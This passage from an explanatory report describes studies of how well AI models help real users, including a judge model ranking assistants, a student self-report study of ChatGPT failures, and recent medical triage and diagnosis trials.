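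The trained model has only seen users of one platform, and asking for a second reply doesn't prove that the user preferred it. Users may also prefer a less successful reply. The woman with the headache, for example, might well prefer one that blames stress to one that sends her to hospital. The judge was built on Tencent's Hunyuan-3, one of the seven assistants it ranked. Hunyuan-3 came third, so there is no obvious favouritism, but an independent judge would be safer.

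### Asking users what happened

Users can also report on their own conversations. Ojewale and colleagues gave 26 students a browser extension for submitting ChatGPT conversations with notes on what they wanted, how it went and how satisfied they were. They collected 194 usable conversations over two weeks. Satisfaction averaged 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 conversations (23%) failed to meet the user's goal. One student rated a conversation 4 after 16 follow-up messages, while noting that about a tenth of it was inaccurate.

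Misinterpretation was the most common kind of failure, with 15 cases, compared with 7 for factual errors. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges, so a long conversation may be a sign of trouble rather than of the user's interest. Someone reading only the transcripts would have missed some of these failures, because only the user knew what the reply was for.

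The students chose which conversations to submit, so 23% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails them. The method also misses failures that users don't notice, because the coders counted a failure only if the user had signalled one. The woman with the headache, for example, would probably have reported a helpful chat. Self-reports are therefore good for finding misunderstandings that annoy people, but not those that leave them confidently wrong.

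### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the medical study with current models. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tests a newer product, but on 60 written cases without users, so it corresponds only to the part of that study that tested models alone.

Results are better for trained users. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which details of a case matter and can judge a list of suggestions, the two points where the public lost most of the benefit.

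The closest thing to a replication is a Chinese trial that randomly assigns members of the public to use either DeepSeek or a search engine when judging common illnesses. According to its registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, the trial aims to compare people using a model with the model alone and with doctors. No results seem to have appeared yet.
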